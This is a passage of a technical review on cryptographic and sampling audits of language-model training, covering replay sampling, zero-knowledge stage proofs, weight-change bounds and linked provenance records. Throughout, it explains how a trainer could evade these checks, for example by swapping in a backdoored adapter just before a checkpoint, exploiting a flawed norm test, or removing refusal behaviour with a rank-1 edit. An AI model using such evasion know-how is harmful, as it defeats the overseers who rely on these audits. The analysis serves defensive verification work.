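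The figure for one bad step matters most for safety fine-tuning, because a trainer can prepare a backdoored adapter in private, swap it in at a single step and train honestly afterwards. Xia and colleagues note that every later step can then be a correct computation from the corrupted state. Each replay starts at a checkpoint, so sampling a step shortly after the swap can also expose it. The trainer can limit this by making the swap at the last step before a checkpoint.

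Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds of sampling a tampered step by ranking steps according to the reported change in loss and the size of the weight update. The 15% of steps that look most unusual receive 80% of the samples. On 200-step runs with a 7-billion-weight model, this group contained 9 of the 15 steps where the trainer had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where the trainer had skipped the update. For the learning-rate attack, 19 samples gave a 90% chance of catching a tampered step, instead of 74. For skipped updates, two of the three runs needed 92 samples, more than plain random sampling would need.

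These sample sizes also assume that the auditor knows how many bad steps there are and where they rank, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The trainer supplies the reported figures, so it can make a bad step look ordinary.

Replaying a step takes about as long as training it. In one test, training a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps took 363 seconds. The audit sampled ten steps and rejected the run at the eighth of these because of a false update size. By then it had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time. An auditor saves more time when the run is longer and the sample is sparser.

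*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does not require identical GPUs. Its system measures in advance how much gradients differ between honest runs on different hardware and rejects larger differences. It accepts a training run by default, and a committee replays randomly selected intervals. For a run of one million steps, the paper estimates that checking 5% of the run in intervals of 2,000 steps would add 14.3% to the total computation. With intervals of one step, the total would be 16.5 times that of unverified training, because the committee would have to load and authenticate far more checkpoints.

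OVIG rejected every attack that Su and colleagues tried on the intervals it audited. To deter cheating in the rest, the trainer puts down a deposit and loses it if caught. At a 5% audit rate, the required deposit was about $493. The published figures fit a deposit equal to the cheater's gain divided by the audit rate, plus the committee's costs, with a gain of about $24. That gain may be realistic for a contractor skipping some work. If a false safety certificate is worth $10 million to a company, the deposit would have to be $200 million.

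Both systems are designed for a client who hires an untrusted contractor to do the training. The client already knows the data, so showing it to an auditor may be acceptable. It may not be when a regulator checks a company's private safety training, because neither system keeps the audited parts private.

### Spot-checking all of pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to sample a whole pretraining run without revealing the data or the model's design. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. They also cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply that cost by about 500,000.

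Their design has the following parts:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a full description of one training step.
2. During training, it publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step.
3. A device on the network, controlled by the auditor, independently hashes the traffic between machines. This makes it harder for the trainer to invent records of a run that never happened.
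4. The auditor picks a step and some entries at random. The trainer recomputes that part from saved weights and proves in zero knowledge that the entries are correct and match the published roots.

Encoding the GPU's floating-point rounding makes proving very expensive. For one step of Llama 3.1 405B, a proof that covers every entry needs 5.5 × 10¹⁸ elementary constraints by the paper's count. Sampling 4,605 entries per matrix product, and fewer for attention, reduces this to 2.6 × 10¹³. Proving the step would still take about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. At the same rate, a proof that covers every entry would cost about $3 billion.

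The suggested plan improves on the factor of 500,000 by checking much less. For a run of 100,000 steps, it includes 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 of one or a few layers, and 10 of complete steps. The proofs would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Most of the remaining overhead comes from deterministic training.

With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing a deviation that affects 1% of the entries is about 10⁻²⁰. Smaller deviations are much easier to hide. A single row of a 16,384 by 16,384 matrix contains 0.006% of its entries. If a trainer altered only that row, the samples would miss it

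(1 − 1/16,384)⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 75%

of the time, even though the auditor had chosen the right matrix at the right step. Choosing the right step is unlikely too. If the 10,000 single-operation checks fall at random, there is about a 10% chance that any of them lands on a particular step, and each covers only one of the roughly 2,600 matrix products in that step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues can raise the number of samples, and they list a formal analysis of small deviations as an open problem.

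This sampling suits claims about large quantities, such as how much data the trainer used, but it is much weaker at detecting a few deliberate changes to the weights.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from deterministic training on a 7-billion-weight model and estimated the other figures, including those for a 405-billion-weight model. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of full backpropagation in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has demonstrated for even a million-weight transformer. The base design excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

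If the spot checks worked as estimated, they would add 0.02 to 0.10 times the cost of pretraining. A full stage proof, at 137 times the stage's training cost, would add 137q times the cost of pretraining. The stage proof would therefore be more expensive once q exceeds a threshold between 0.00015 and 0.0007, and even DeepSeek-V3's small post-training stage was above that range. For the extra money, the stage proof checks every operation in the stage.

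### When to re-run, sample or prove

| Method | Extra work | Who sees the data | What it can miss | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-run | About one more training run, plus slower training | Auditor | No deviation from the stated procedure, on matching hardware | Exact replays of models up to 14B |
| ReplayAudit | 13–50% slower training at 7B, plus the replays | Auditor, for the sampled parts | One bad step in 200, up to 95% of the time with 10 samples | Prototype tested at 7B |
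| OVIG | 14.3% at a 5% audit rate | Committee | Anything in the other 95%, and very small deviations | Tested system with modelled costs |
| Stage proof | 137 to about 1,100 times the training | Nobody | No deviation from the proved statement | Measurements of single steps |
| Spot-checked pretraining | 2–10% | Nobody | Rare or small deviations | Design and estimates |

If the company can let a trusted auditor see the data, the auditor should re-run the stage. Re-running takes far less computation than producing a proof, and it checks every step. It is the better choice unless the stage is too large for the auditor to repeat.

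Sampling makes sense for such large stages when cheating would require many bad steps, as with a contractor who skips a tenth of the work. It can also deter a single bad step if the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. Without such a penalty, an auditor looking for a backdoor shouldn't rely on sampling.

If nobody outside the company may see the data, the company can prove either every step or a random sample of steps. Xia and colleagues trace sampling to VeriML, an earlier system for much simpler models. In the 1,000-step example, if ten steps are bad, proving about 205 gives a 90% chance of catching at least one and reduces the proving time from 23 GPU-days to less than five. If only one step is bad, the same chance of catching it requires proving 900 steps, which saves little over proving them all.

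A full proof is affordable only for small stages. Proving costs 137 to 1,110 times as much as training, so a $100,000 proving budget covers a stage that costs between $90 and $730 to train. Many adapter runs fall within that range, but a large reinforcement learning stage costs far more.

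## Proving limits on the weight change instead of the procedure

A stage proof takes a lot of computation, mainly because it covers every training step. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) instead prove a limit on the resulting weight change. The trainer commits to the base weights W₀ and the new weights W*, then proves that the difference Δ = W* − W₀ is small, low in rank or sparse. The proof doesn't cover how Δ arose, so the trainer could have used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or edited the weights by hand.

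Shang and colleagues assume that the base model's provider is trustworthy but that whoever fine-tunes it may not be. The verifier sets a structural bound in advance on the change to each weight matrix, for example a change of rank at most 8 in the attention matrices and no change anywhere else.

### Testing rank and sparsity

An adapter of rank r changes a matrix by a sum of r products, each of one column and one row. To test for this, Shang and colleagues turn each matrix into a polynomial in which the entry in row i and column j multiplies XⁱYʲ. The adapter's columns and rows become polynomials fₖ(X) and gₖ(Y). The trainer commits to all of them, the verifier picks a random point (x, y), and the trainer opens the commitments there. The verifier accepts if

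P*(x, y) − P₀(x, y) = Σₖ fₖ(x) · gₖ(y)

where P* and P₀ are the polynomials of the new and the base matrix.

Suppose Δ has rows (2, 4) and (3, 6). This is the column (2, 3) times the row (1, 2), so f = 2 + 3X and g = 1 + 2Y. At the point (5, 7), the right side is 17 · 15 = 255, and the left side is 2 + 4·7 + 3·5 + 6·35 = 255. If the trainer had changed the 6 to a 7, the left side would be 290. The changed matrix has rank 2, so no single pair f and g can match it at more than a tiny fraction of points. For matrices up to 4096 by 4096 and a 256-bit prime, a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³.

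The sparsity test treats the whole model as one long list of n weights. The trainer commits to an indicator vector u, which has a 1 for each changed weight and a 0 for every other, and to a vector Δ′ of the declared changes. It proves that u contains at most k ones and that Δ′ is zero wherever u is zero. The verifier then picks a random vector c, and the trainer proves that

c · W* − c · W₀ = c · Δ′

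For example, if the base weights are (4, 7, 1, 9), the declared change adds 1 to the second weight, and the random numbers are c = (3, 5, 2, 6), both sides equal 5. If the trainer also adds 2 to the last weight without declaring it, the left side becomes 17 while the right side stays at 5. An undeclared change passes only if the random numbers cancel it, which has a probability of one divided by the prime.

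An implementation must also prove that every entry of u is 0 or 1. Otherwise the trainer could mark half the changed weights with 1 and half with −1, and the count would come to zero. The protocol describes u as binary but doesn't list this check among the things the trainer proves.

### Why the norm test fails

The norm of Δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To show that it is at most ε, Shang and colleagues use random projections. The verifier draws m vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, and the trainer proves that the product of each vector with Δ lies between −τ and τ. They set

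m = 4 ln(1/δ)/ε², rounded up

τ = ε √(2 ln(2m/δ))

and claim that, except with probability δ, an accepted change has a norm of at most (1 + γ)ε, where

γ = √(ln(2m/δ)/ln(1/δ)) − 1

With ε = 1 and δ = 2⁻⁴⁰, this gives 111 projections, a threshold of about 8.14, and a claimed bound of about 1.09.

A trainer can beat this test by changing a single weight by 8. Each random vector multiplies that change by +1 or −1, so every projection is 8 or −8, whatever vectors the verifier draws. All 111 projections lie below the threshold, so the test accepts a change more than seven times as large as the claimed bound.

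The test detects changes spread over many weights more reliably than the single-entry example, but still not reliably enough. Their projections roughly follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the norm of the change, so the norm would have to reach about 6.7 before the test detected the change with the promised probability.

The proof misuses a standard inequality, which states that a projection is rarely much larger than the norm. The theorem needs the opposite kind of statement, that a large norm often produces a large projection. By the inequality, a projection of a change of norm 1.1 has at most about a 3 in a trillion chance of exceeding 8.14. The proof uses the inequality as if it showed that the projection almost certainly exceeds 8.14.

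Requiring more confidence widens the gap, because τ grows as δ shrinks. At δ = 2⁻⁸⁰, a single weight can move by 11. The number of projections also depends on the units of the weights. If the trainer stores every weight multiplied by 50, ε becomes 50 and the formula gives one projection. Changing two weights by a million each would then pass half the time, because the changes cancel whenever the projection gives them opposite signs.

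The newest version of the paper keeps the faulty step, but it adds a formula for γ, which an earlier version left as an unspecified constant in its bound of (1 + γ)ε. It also reports that the test rejected 99.6% of changes with 1.5 times the permitted norm. With the settings above, a test using the published formulas would reject a spread-out change of that size about six times in a million. Even with δ at 1%, it would reject such a change only about 12% of the time. The experiment therefore probably used a different threshold.

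### Proving the sum of squares

The repair is to prove the norm itself:

Σᵢ (W*ᵢ − W₀ᵢ)² ≤ ε²

The left side is a sum of products, so the trainer can prove its value with sumcheck. For 7 billion weights, this takes 33 rounds. The trainer then opens the two weight commitments at one random point and uses a range proof to show that the total is at most ε².

The trainer must also prove that each entry of Δ is small enough to keep the true sum of squares below the prime, because the arithmetic wraps around there. Modulo 13, for example, a change of 5 in one weight and 1 in another gives 25 + 1 = 26, which counts as 0. The condition is easy to meet with a 254-bit prime, since if each difference fits in 32 bits, 7 billion squares add up to less than 2⁹⁷.

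The paper already contains a direct check of this kind as a baseline. It uses Groth16, a general-purpose proof system that needs a trusted setup, and the proof is 192 bytes long.

That small proof also bears on the paper's claim that, for changes without structure, proofs must grow in proportion to the number of weights. Shang and colleagues conclude from this that short proofs need a limit on norm, rank or sparsity. In the earlier version, they state the bound for proofs that must withstand a trainer with unlimited computing power. They acknowledge that it doesn't restrict general succinct proofs, which, like most practical systems, only have to withstand trainers with realistic computing power.

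The theorem, as the earlier version states it, is wrong even in its own model. To simplify the argument, the model lets the verifier see both W₀ and W*. The verifier can then count the changed weights without a proof, so a proof of length zero satisfies every requirement. The argument for the theorem also needs one party to compute the proof from both sets of weights, although that party knows only one of them.

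A general proof still requires the prover to process every weight. The three special constructions do too, because the trainer has to commit to the whole model.

### Proof sizes

The earlier version gives the following sizes and times for a model with 7 billion weights, divided into blocks such as single weight matrices.

| Test | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, one block | 20–40 KB | 14 ms |
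| Rank 8, one block | 4–10 KB | 5 ms |
| 100 changed weights, one block | 3–5 KB | 9 ms |
| Whole model | 3.8 MB | 310 ms |

Producing the proof for the whole model took 8.2 minutes on a server with 32 processor cores and one A100.

The norm figures don't fit the formulas. The experiments used ε = 0.05 and δ below 2⁻³⁰, which requires at least 33,000 projections, each with its own commitment. At 32 bytes each, the commitments alone take up more than 1 MB per block.

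The newest version reports tests on synthetic data and on a fine-tuned GPT-2. Its prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so its timings are not comparable with those of a complete system like Groth16. The small proof sizes are plausible for the rank test, which opens only a few values per matrix, but there is less reason to rely on the proving times.

### Merged adapters and rounding

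The rank test suits low-rank adapters in theory, but most models store their weights in 16 bits or fewer. Merging an adapter into such a model rounds W₀ + BA to that precision, so the difference between the stored matrices is no longer BA.

Suppose the base weights are whole numbers and the file can store only whole numbers. An adapter adds a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.6), which has rank 1. After rounding, the stored difference has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which has rank 2. In a large matrix, the rounding errors in different rows follow no common pattern, so they can raise the rank almost to the maximum. An honest trainer who used a rank-8 adapter would then fail a test that requires the stored difference to have rank 8 or less.

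Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured how much rounding changes a real adapter in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*. They fine-tuned Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, to make fewer mistakes in long coding tasks. BF16, the usual 16-bit format, keeps only about three significant digits, so a weight has to change by 0.2% to 0.4% before its stored value changes. The median change from the adapter was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring BF16 values. Only 2.6% of the stored weights changed, and the norm of the stored change was 34% of the norm of the adapter's update.

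The stored change also pointed in a different direction from the intended update, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). Calculated from these two figures, the rounding error is 97% of the size of the update. An error that large would be hard to treat as a small correction to a low-rank matrix.

Formats with fewer bits lose more of the update. When Sandha's team merged the same adapter into NVIDIA's release with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, 93% of the update was lost, and none of the 4-bit weights changed. In *Sol-H3* (2026), merging an adapter into a video model's BF16 weights produced a 35% error in the output, compared with 6% when the merged weights stayed in 32 bits.

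The simplest solution is to leave the adapter unmerged. The trainer commits to B and A as separate matrices next to the unchanged base. If B has eight columns, BA has rank at most 8, so the test needs no proof beyond the shape of the committed matrices. Keeping the adapter separate adds computation every time the model runs. In one run measured in *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reading the prompt took 5.6% longer and generating text took 24% longer.

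A company that wants to ship a single file can instead prove the merge:

W* = round(W₀ + BA)

Sumcheck proves the product BA, and a range check on each weight proves the rounding. Both are done once, after training. With adapters on all 32 value projections of Llama-2-7B, as in VeriLoRA, there are about 540 million rounded weights to check. A single 1,024-token training example needs ten times as many softmax lookups, so proving the merge should add little work to a stage proof, even if each weight takes several lookups.

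The statement has to specify the exact rounding rule. Li and colleagues compared programs that convert weights to NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, and no two gave identical output. Allowing a tolerance would be too loose, as it was in Verifiable Fine-Tuning. A tolerance of half a rounding step would let a trainer using weights in a finer format change each weight by 0.2% or more, while the entire stored Nemotron update had a norm 0.003% of that of the weights it was added to.

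Two newer training methods avoid the mismatch. Sandha and colleagues round the merged weights at every training step and compute the loss on the rounded model, so the weights they train are the ones they release. A stage proof of that procedure would end at the released file, but it would have to include the rounding in every step. Li and colleagues work with 4-bit models, where each weight is a 4-bit code multiplied by a scale shared with neighbouring weights. They train only the scales, so the codes, which make up about 90% of the file, stay identical to the base model's. Their merge is exact, whereas in their tests an ordinary merge into such a model could wipe out the fine-tuning, lowering accuracy by up to 39 percentage points.

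### What a bound allows

None of the three bounds can show that a model received safety training. Reversing every change turns Δ into −Δ, which has the same norm, rank and number of changed weights. If an update that makes the model refuse more often satisfies a bound, so does the opposite update. Δ = 0 also satisfies every bound, so the trainer can submit the base model unchanged.

A norm bound also does little to stop targeted changes. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, a change of norm ε spread evenly at random shifts the output for an input x by about ε‖x‖/64, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. A backdoor needs a large effect on certain inputs and little effect on others, which a rank-1 change of the same norm can provide. It can shift the output by the full ε‖x‖ for inputs along one chosen direction, and by only about ε‖x‖/64 for typical other inputs.

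A weight change can have very low rank and still greatly alter how a model behaves. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Each had a single direction in its internal state whose removal largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Someone can build this removal into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the internal state with W − vvᵀW, where v is the unit vector in that direction. The subtracted matrix has rank 1, so even the strictest rank bound that permits any change would accept it. A norm bound might catch this edit, which would typically change a matrix with 4,096 rows by about 1.6% of its norm.

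Ordinary training can do similar damage. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that training a single rank-1 adapter on a narrow set of harmful advice was enough to make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.

Weight changes with very small norms can matter as well. The Nemotron update changed the adapted weights by 0.0031% of their norm, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command line, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. A norm bound cannot distinguish this update from a harmful one with the same norm. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that rank-1 adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

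Shang and colleagues accept that a trainer can do harm within the bounds, and they recommend separate tests of behaviour. But they argue that the bounds limit attackers considerably, because backdoors and safety removal typically need large changes or coordinated ones across several layers. The rank-1 results are evidence against relying on this argument.

Their advice on setting the bounds leaves even more room. They suggest a norm limit of two to three times what honest training produces. With a limit of three times, a trainer could carry out the honest training and add a second, unrelated change 2.8 times as large as the honest one. If the verifier doesn't know the training method, they suggest a rank limit of twice the adapter's rank, which leaves room for a second adapter of the same rank.

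### How sparse reinforcement learning updates are

Reinforcement learning seems well suited to the sparsity test. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training with reinforcement learning and preference methods. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

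These figures count two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, so a BF16 weight near 0.001 can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a comparison equivalent to exact equality and found fewer unchanged weights, from 36% to 92% for reinforcement learning and from 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. For example, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, at 77.4% unchanged with the fixed tolerance, while Zhu's team found 53.8%. The lower figures are the relevant ones here because a cryptographic test compares exact values.

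The sparsity comes largely from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% keep the same BF16 value because the updates are too small to change it. The trainer's 32-bit copy stores these small updates, and over many steps some add up to enough to change the BF16 value. Zhu and colleagues eliminated most of the sparsity just by raising the learning rate, and Wu and colleagues saw it decline as training went on. So a verifier who sets the limit before training can't know how many weights honest training will change.

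The limit on changed weights would also have to be far higher than the sparsity proofs in the table allow. In a model with 7 billion weights, the exact figures correspond to between 560 million and 4.5 billion changed weights, while those proofs allow 100. A rank bound would not help either, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. For full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the norm is therefore the only practical bound of the three.

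Sparse updates don't save much work in stage proofs either. A prover could recommit to just the 1% of BF16 weights that change at a step, but it would still need new commitments to the 32-bit weights and the optimizer averages, nearly all of which change.

### Where a bound helps

Structural bounds are most useful when they show that a specific part of the model didn't change at all. If the company commits to each layer separately and uses no secret random numbers, a frozen layer has the same commitment as in the base model, so the verifier only has to compare two short values. If the base model is hidden and the commitments are randomized, the company adds a short proof that both commitments contain the same weights.

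If the lower layers are frozen, their output for any text is the same as in the base model, provided both models run on the same arithmetic. For example, if only the top 8 of 32 layers have adapters, an auditor's detector that reads the output of layer 24 to flag dangerous requests will give the same results on the fine-tuned model as on the base model, however the company trained the layers above. Freezing upper layers doesn't guarantee that their output stays the same, because their inputs may have changed.

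A norm bound can also reveal a swapped model. A company might claim to have fine-tuned an approved base but deliver a different model of the same shape. Two independently trained sets of weights have little in common, so the norm of their difference would be roughly √2 times that of either one. This is more than a hundred times a limit of 1% of the base norm, and even the faulty projection test with 111 projections would almost never accept the swapped model. The bound would still accept a tampered copy of the approved base if the tampering was small.

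The computation needed to prove a norm bound doesn't depend on the length of training. The repaired norm test needs one range check per weight, or about 7 billion for a 7-billion-weight model. Proving a single pass over one 1,024-token example takes a comparable 5.4 billion softmax lookups, and a stage proof covers thousands of examples. A company can therefore prove a norm bound for a reinforcement learning stage that would take too much computation to prove step by step, or for one whose rollouts it never recorded.

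## Linking stage proofs from base checkpoint to deployed model

A released model has usually gone through several stages. The company in the earlier example might fine-tune a published base on refusals, train it further on preference pairs, merge the adapter, convert the weights to 8 bits and offer the result through an API. Proofs of the separate stages help a regulator only if they form an unbroken chain that ends at the model people use.

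### The linking rule

Each stage proof refers to a commitment to the starting weights and a commitment to the final weights. The verifier joins two proofs by checking that

output commitment of one stage = input commitment of the next

and then checks that the last output commitment matches the weights that the company serves.

Suppose the company secretly trains the model on something else after supervised fine-tuning, which turns θ₁ into θ₁′, and starts preference training from θ₁′. The proof of the preference stage then begins with a commitment to θ₁′, which doesn't match the output of the supervised stage. To hide the extra training, the company would have to open the commitment to θ₁ as if it contained θ₁′, which a binding commitment prevents. It could still hide extra training inside a declared stage, but only if the statement proved for that stage allows it, for instance by not fixing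 the starting values of the optimizer averages.

The rule doesn't reach back before the first link, so a backdoor that the base model already contains breaks no link.

The commitment should cover more than the weight matrices, because a different tokenizer or chat template can change a model's answers even if the weights stay the same. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed list of hashes for all of a model's files, and a commitment can cover the same list.

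A link also depends on the verifier's software checking it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested the refactored public release of *zkLLM* and found that a proof still passed after they flipped weights, because the code didn't tie the weight values to the claim. An auditor should try the same test before relying on a prover. Tying the proof to the weights needn't take long. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-weight model, opening the committed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the whole proof took between 38 and 253 seconds.

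### A record with five entries

The company's record could look like this, with c for commitments to full sets of weights and a for commitments to adapters.

| Entry | Input → output | Other fields | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published base | none → c₀ | Publisher, revision, file hashes | Anyone can hash the files |
| Supervised fine-tuning | c₀, a₀ → c₀, a₁ | Data commitment, procedure, beacon seed, number of steps | Stage proof |
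| Preference training | c₀, a₁ → c₀, a₂ | Committed preference pairs, procedure, reference model, checkpoint hashes | Signed report of an auditor who replayed 74 of 200 steps |
| Adapter merge | c₀, a₂ → c₁ | Adapter scale, rounding rule | Auditor recomputes the file and signs its hash |
| 8-bit conversion | c₁ → c₂ | Group size, scale rule, software version | Auditor recomputes the file, or the company proves the rounding |

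Until the merge, the model consists of a base and an adapter, so the record has to carry forward the commitments to both. If it linked only the adapters, the company could merge a₂ into a different base.

Even a mechanical step like the 8-bit conversion needs its own fields. A common rule splits the weights into small groups, divides each weight by its group's scale s, and rounds the result. The scale is the group's largest absolute weight divided by 127. For the group (0.50, −0.31, 0.02, 1.27), s is 0.01 and the stored numbers are 50, −31, 2 and 127. A proof has to show that each weight w and its stored number q satisfy |w − s·q| ≤ s/2, and that s was computed from the largest absolute weight. Without the check on s, the company could choose s = 0.1, which gives 5, −3, 0 and 13 and sets the third weight to zero.

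The whole record is only as strong as its weakest entry. Suppose the supervised stage consists of 16,000 proofs, each with a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A false stage gets through only if at least one false proof does, so the errors add up to at most

16,000 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁸⁶

If the proofs derive their challenges from hashes, the company can also retry in private, but even 2⁶⁰ attempts have at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success. The preference stage is far weaker, because replaying 74 of 200 steps misses a single bad step 63% of the time. The proofs' error is negligible by comparison, so a better proof of the supervised stage wouldn't help. Any additional effort should go into replaying the other 126 steps.

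A weak entry after the refusal training is also worse than an equally weak entry for the data conversion before it, because later training can undo the refusals. From this record, a reader who doesn't trust the auditor learns that an earlier version of the model went through refusal training, but not whether the model still refuses.

### Compressing the record

Checking 16,000 separate proofs may take much longer than the 8.3 hours estimated earlier for a 3-billion-weight model. Xia and colleagues found that verifying one VeriLoRA proof for a 7-billion-weight model and a 512-token text took 17.7 seconds. At that rate, the supervised stage alone would take 79 hours to check.

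Verifiable Fine-Tuning uses recursive proofs to merge the proofs of the steps in a stage, and the same method can merge the proofs of whole stages. To check the merged proof, the verifier needs only the first and last commitments and the list of procedures with their conditions on the data. The list has to stay public, because otherwise the merged proof shows only that some sequence of stages connects the two models.

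Recursion can't strengthen the evidence for the sampled entry. The merged proof can confirm that the auditor signed the report, but the auditor still had a 63% chance of missing one bad step. A compressed record should therefore state what kind of evidence supports each entry, so that readers can see which entry is weak.

### Existing proofs for a whole pipeline

Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, apply the same idea to the whole pipeline, from raw data to the model's answers. Each process checks the previous process's commitments, does its own work, commits to the results and proves that it did all this correctly. They advise against a single proof for the whole pipeline because it would need a new design for each architecture and data format and would require proving the training again for every answer. A proof system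 that suits training may also be slow for inference.

Their review found working proofs for parts of all six steps, mostly at small scale.

| Step | What worked by mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Checking raw data | Signatures from cameras and editing software |
| Selecting and processing data | Proofs of image edits and a few statistical transforms, but not of a full process |
| Training | Proofs for networks of about 10 million weights |
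| Evaluation | Proofs of benchmark results for small models |
| Inference | Proofs for models such as GPT-2 |
| Unlearning | Proofs that a company removed a record and retrained or adjusted the model |

Nobody had linked the proofs for all six stages. Balan and colleagues name two main gaps, one between raw data and training data, and another between training proofs and inference proofs. A training proof shows that a correctly trained model exists, and an inference proof shows that some model gave the answer, but a user needs to know that they are the same model. ZKAudit, the only system they found that links the two proofs directly, uses the same committed weights for both. A copyright audit costs $108, and a more demanding audit costs up to $8,456.

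Proofs now cover much larger language models, but a gap remains between proofs of training and proofs of inference. VeriLoRA proves adapter training and DeepProve proves generation, but the two use different number formats and commitments.

### Number formats and commitment schemes

A single weight can take three different values between the stage proof and the deployed model. For example, the stage proof might end with the integer 20,788 at a scale of 65,536, which represents 0.3172. The released file stores the nearest BF16 value, about 0.3164. The 8-bit version, with s = 0.01, stores 32, which represents 0.32. Each set of weights has its own commitment, so the record needs an entry for each conversion. The conversions must also start from the proved weights, not from those of a separate floating-point run.

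Xia and colleagues suggest running the model itself in a whole-number format that the prover can use directly. They cite evidence that 12-bit whole numbers closely preserve the output of small language models. It is not yet known whether such formats are accurate enough for training.

Different commitment schemes break links even when the weights are identical. VeriLoRA and DeepProve build their commitments on different elliptic curves, which come with different primes, so a verifier can't simply compare the results. One way across is a random sum. After the company has published both commitments, the verifier draws a random 128-bit number rᵢ for each weight wᵢ, and the company proves in both systems that

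s = Σᵢ rᵢ · wᵢ

With 7 billion weights of at most 32 bits, the sum stays below 2¹⁹³, so it doesn't wrap around either prime. Two different sets of weights give the same s with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Both systems also need range checks on the weights and a secret extra term so that s reveals nothing about the weights.

Linking a proof to an ordinary file hash takes more work, because the prover has to compute the hash inside the proof. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), hashing the weights of small image classifiers took about as much work as proving the inference. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues avoid this in *Artemis* (2024) with a special commitment check, which cut the overhead for one image model from 11.5 times to 1.1 times.

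### Merging, distillation and later updates

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained models, often by averaging them. The merged model's entry therefore needs several inputs, and the record becomes a family tree. C2PA, a standard for recording where images and other media come from, already has this structure. Its records list an item's "ingredients", each of which can have its own record.

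With additive commitments that contain no secret randomness, a verifier can check that a merged model is the exact average of two parents without seeing any weights, because the parents' commitments must add up to twice the merged model's. If the average is rounded, the verifier also needs a range check. The entry must also fix the mixing proportions, since a company could otherwise take 99.9% of the result from one parent. If any parent has no record, part of the merged model has an unknown history.

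In distillation, a company trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher. The teacher's weights never enter the student, so the linking rule can't reveal the connection. Only the dataset entry can record it, and that entry should contain the teacher's commitment, the prompts, the sampling seeds and the rule for discarding outputs. An inference proof can then show that the teacher generated the texts. Proving 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take about 25 hours on one H100 at FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second. The teacher also needs its own record. But if the company never mentions the teacher, the commitments look the same as they would if people had written the texts.

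A record also leaves out abandoned branches, which multiply when there are several stages. A company could run supervised fine-tuning five times, start ten preference runs from each result and keep one of the 50 models. The public register described earlier therefore has to cover every stage.

After deployment, every training run or conversion needs another entry. But the old record stays valid, so a provider could return to an older, less safe version and show users that version's genuine record. To detect this, users need a public log showing which version is current, or records that expire. Balan and colleagues found a similar problem in a system for proving unlearning. Users had to check every update to be sure that their data hadn't returned, and nothing showed that the company had deployed the updated model.

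### Proving a private adapter at inference

Some systems link an adapter to its base when the model runs. *ZKLoRA* (Roy, Potash and Villagra, 2025) covers the case where a contributor wants to sell a private adapter to someone who has the base model. This paper is unrelated to the early version of VeriLoRA, which had a similar name.

1. The buyer runs the base model. At each layer with an adapter, the buyer sends the layer's input x to the contributor.
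2. The contributor returns Δ = BAx, and the buyer adds it to the base layer's output Wx.
3. Afterwards, the contributor proves in zero knowledge that each Δ came from its private matrices.
4. The buyer checks the proofs.

For Llama-3.3-70B with 80 adapter modules, each module took about 55 seconds to set up and 47 seconds to prove, or 2.3 hours for all 80 in sequence. Checking takes one to two seconds per module. The test input was only three texts of five tokens each.

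Roy and colleagues' proof establishes only that the arithmetic was correct for the inputs the two sides exchanged, although they describe it as proof that the adapter fits the base model. Random matrices of the right shape would also pass. The protocol doesn't yet include a commitment to the base model's activations, which they plan to add, and its published steps don't include a public commitment to the matrices B and A. In the five-entry record, the proof would have to use the matrices committed in a₂.

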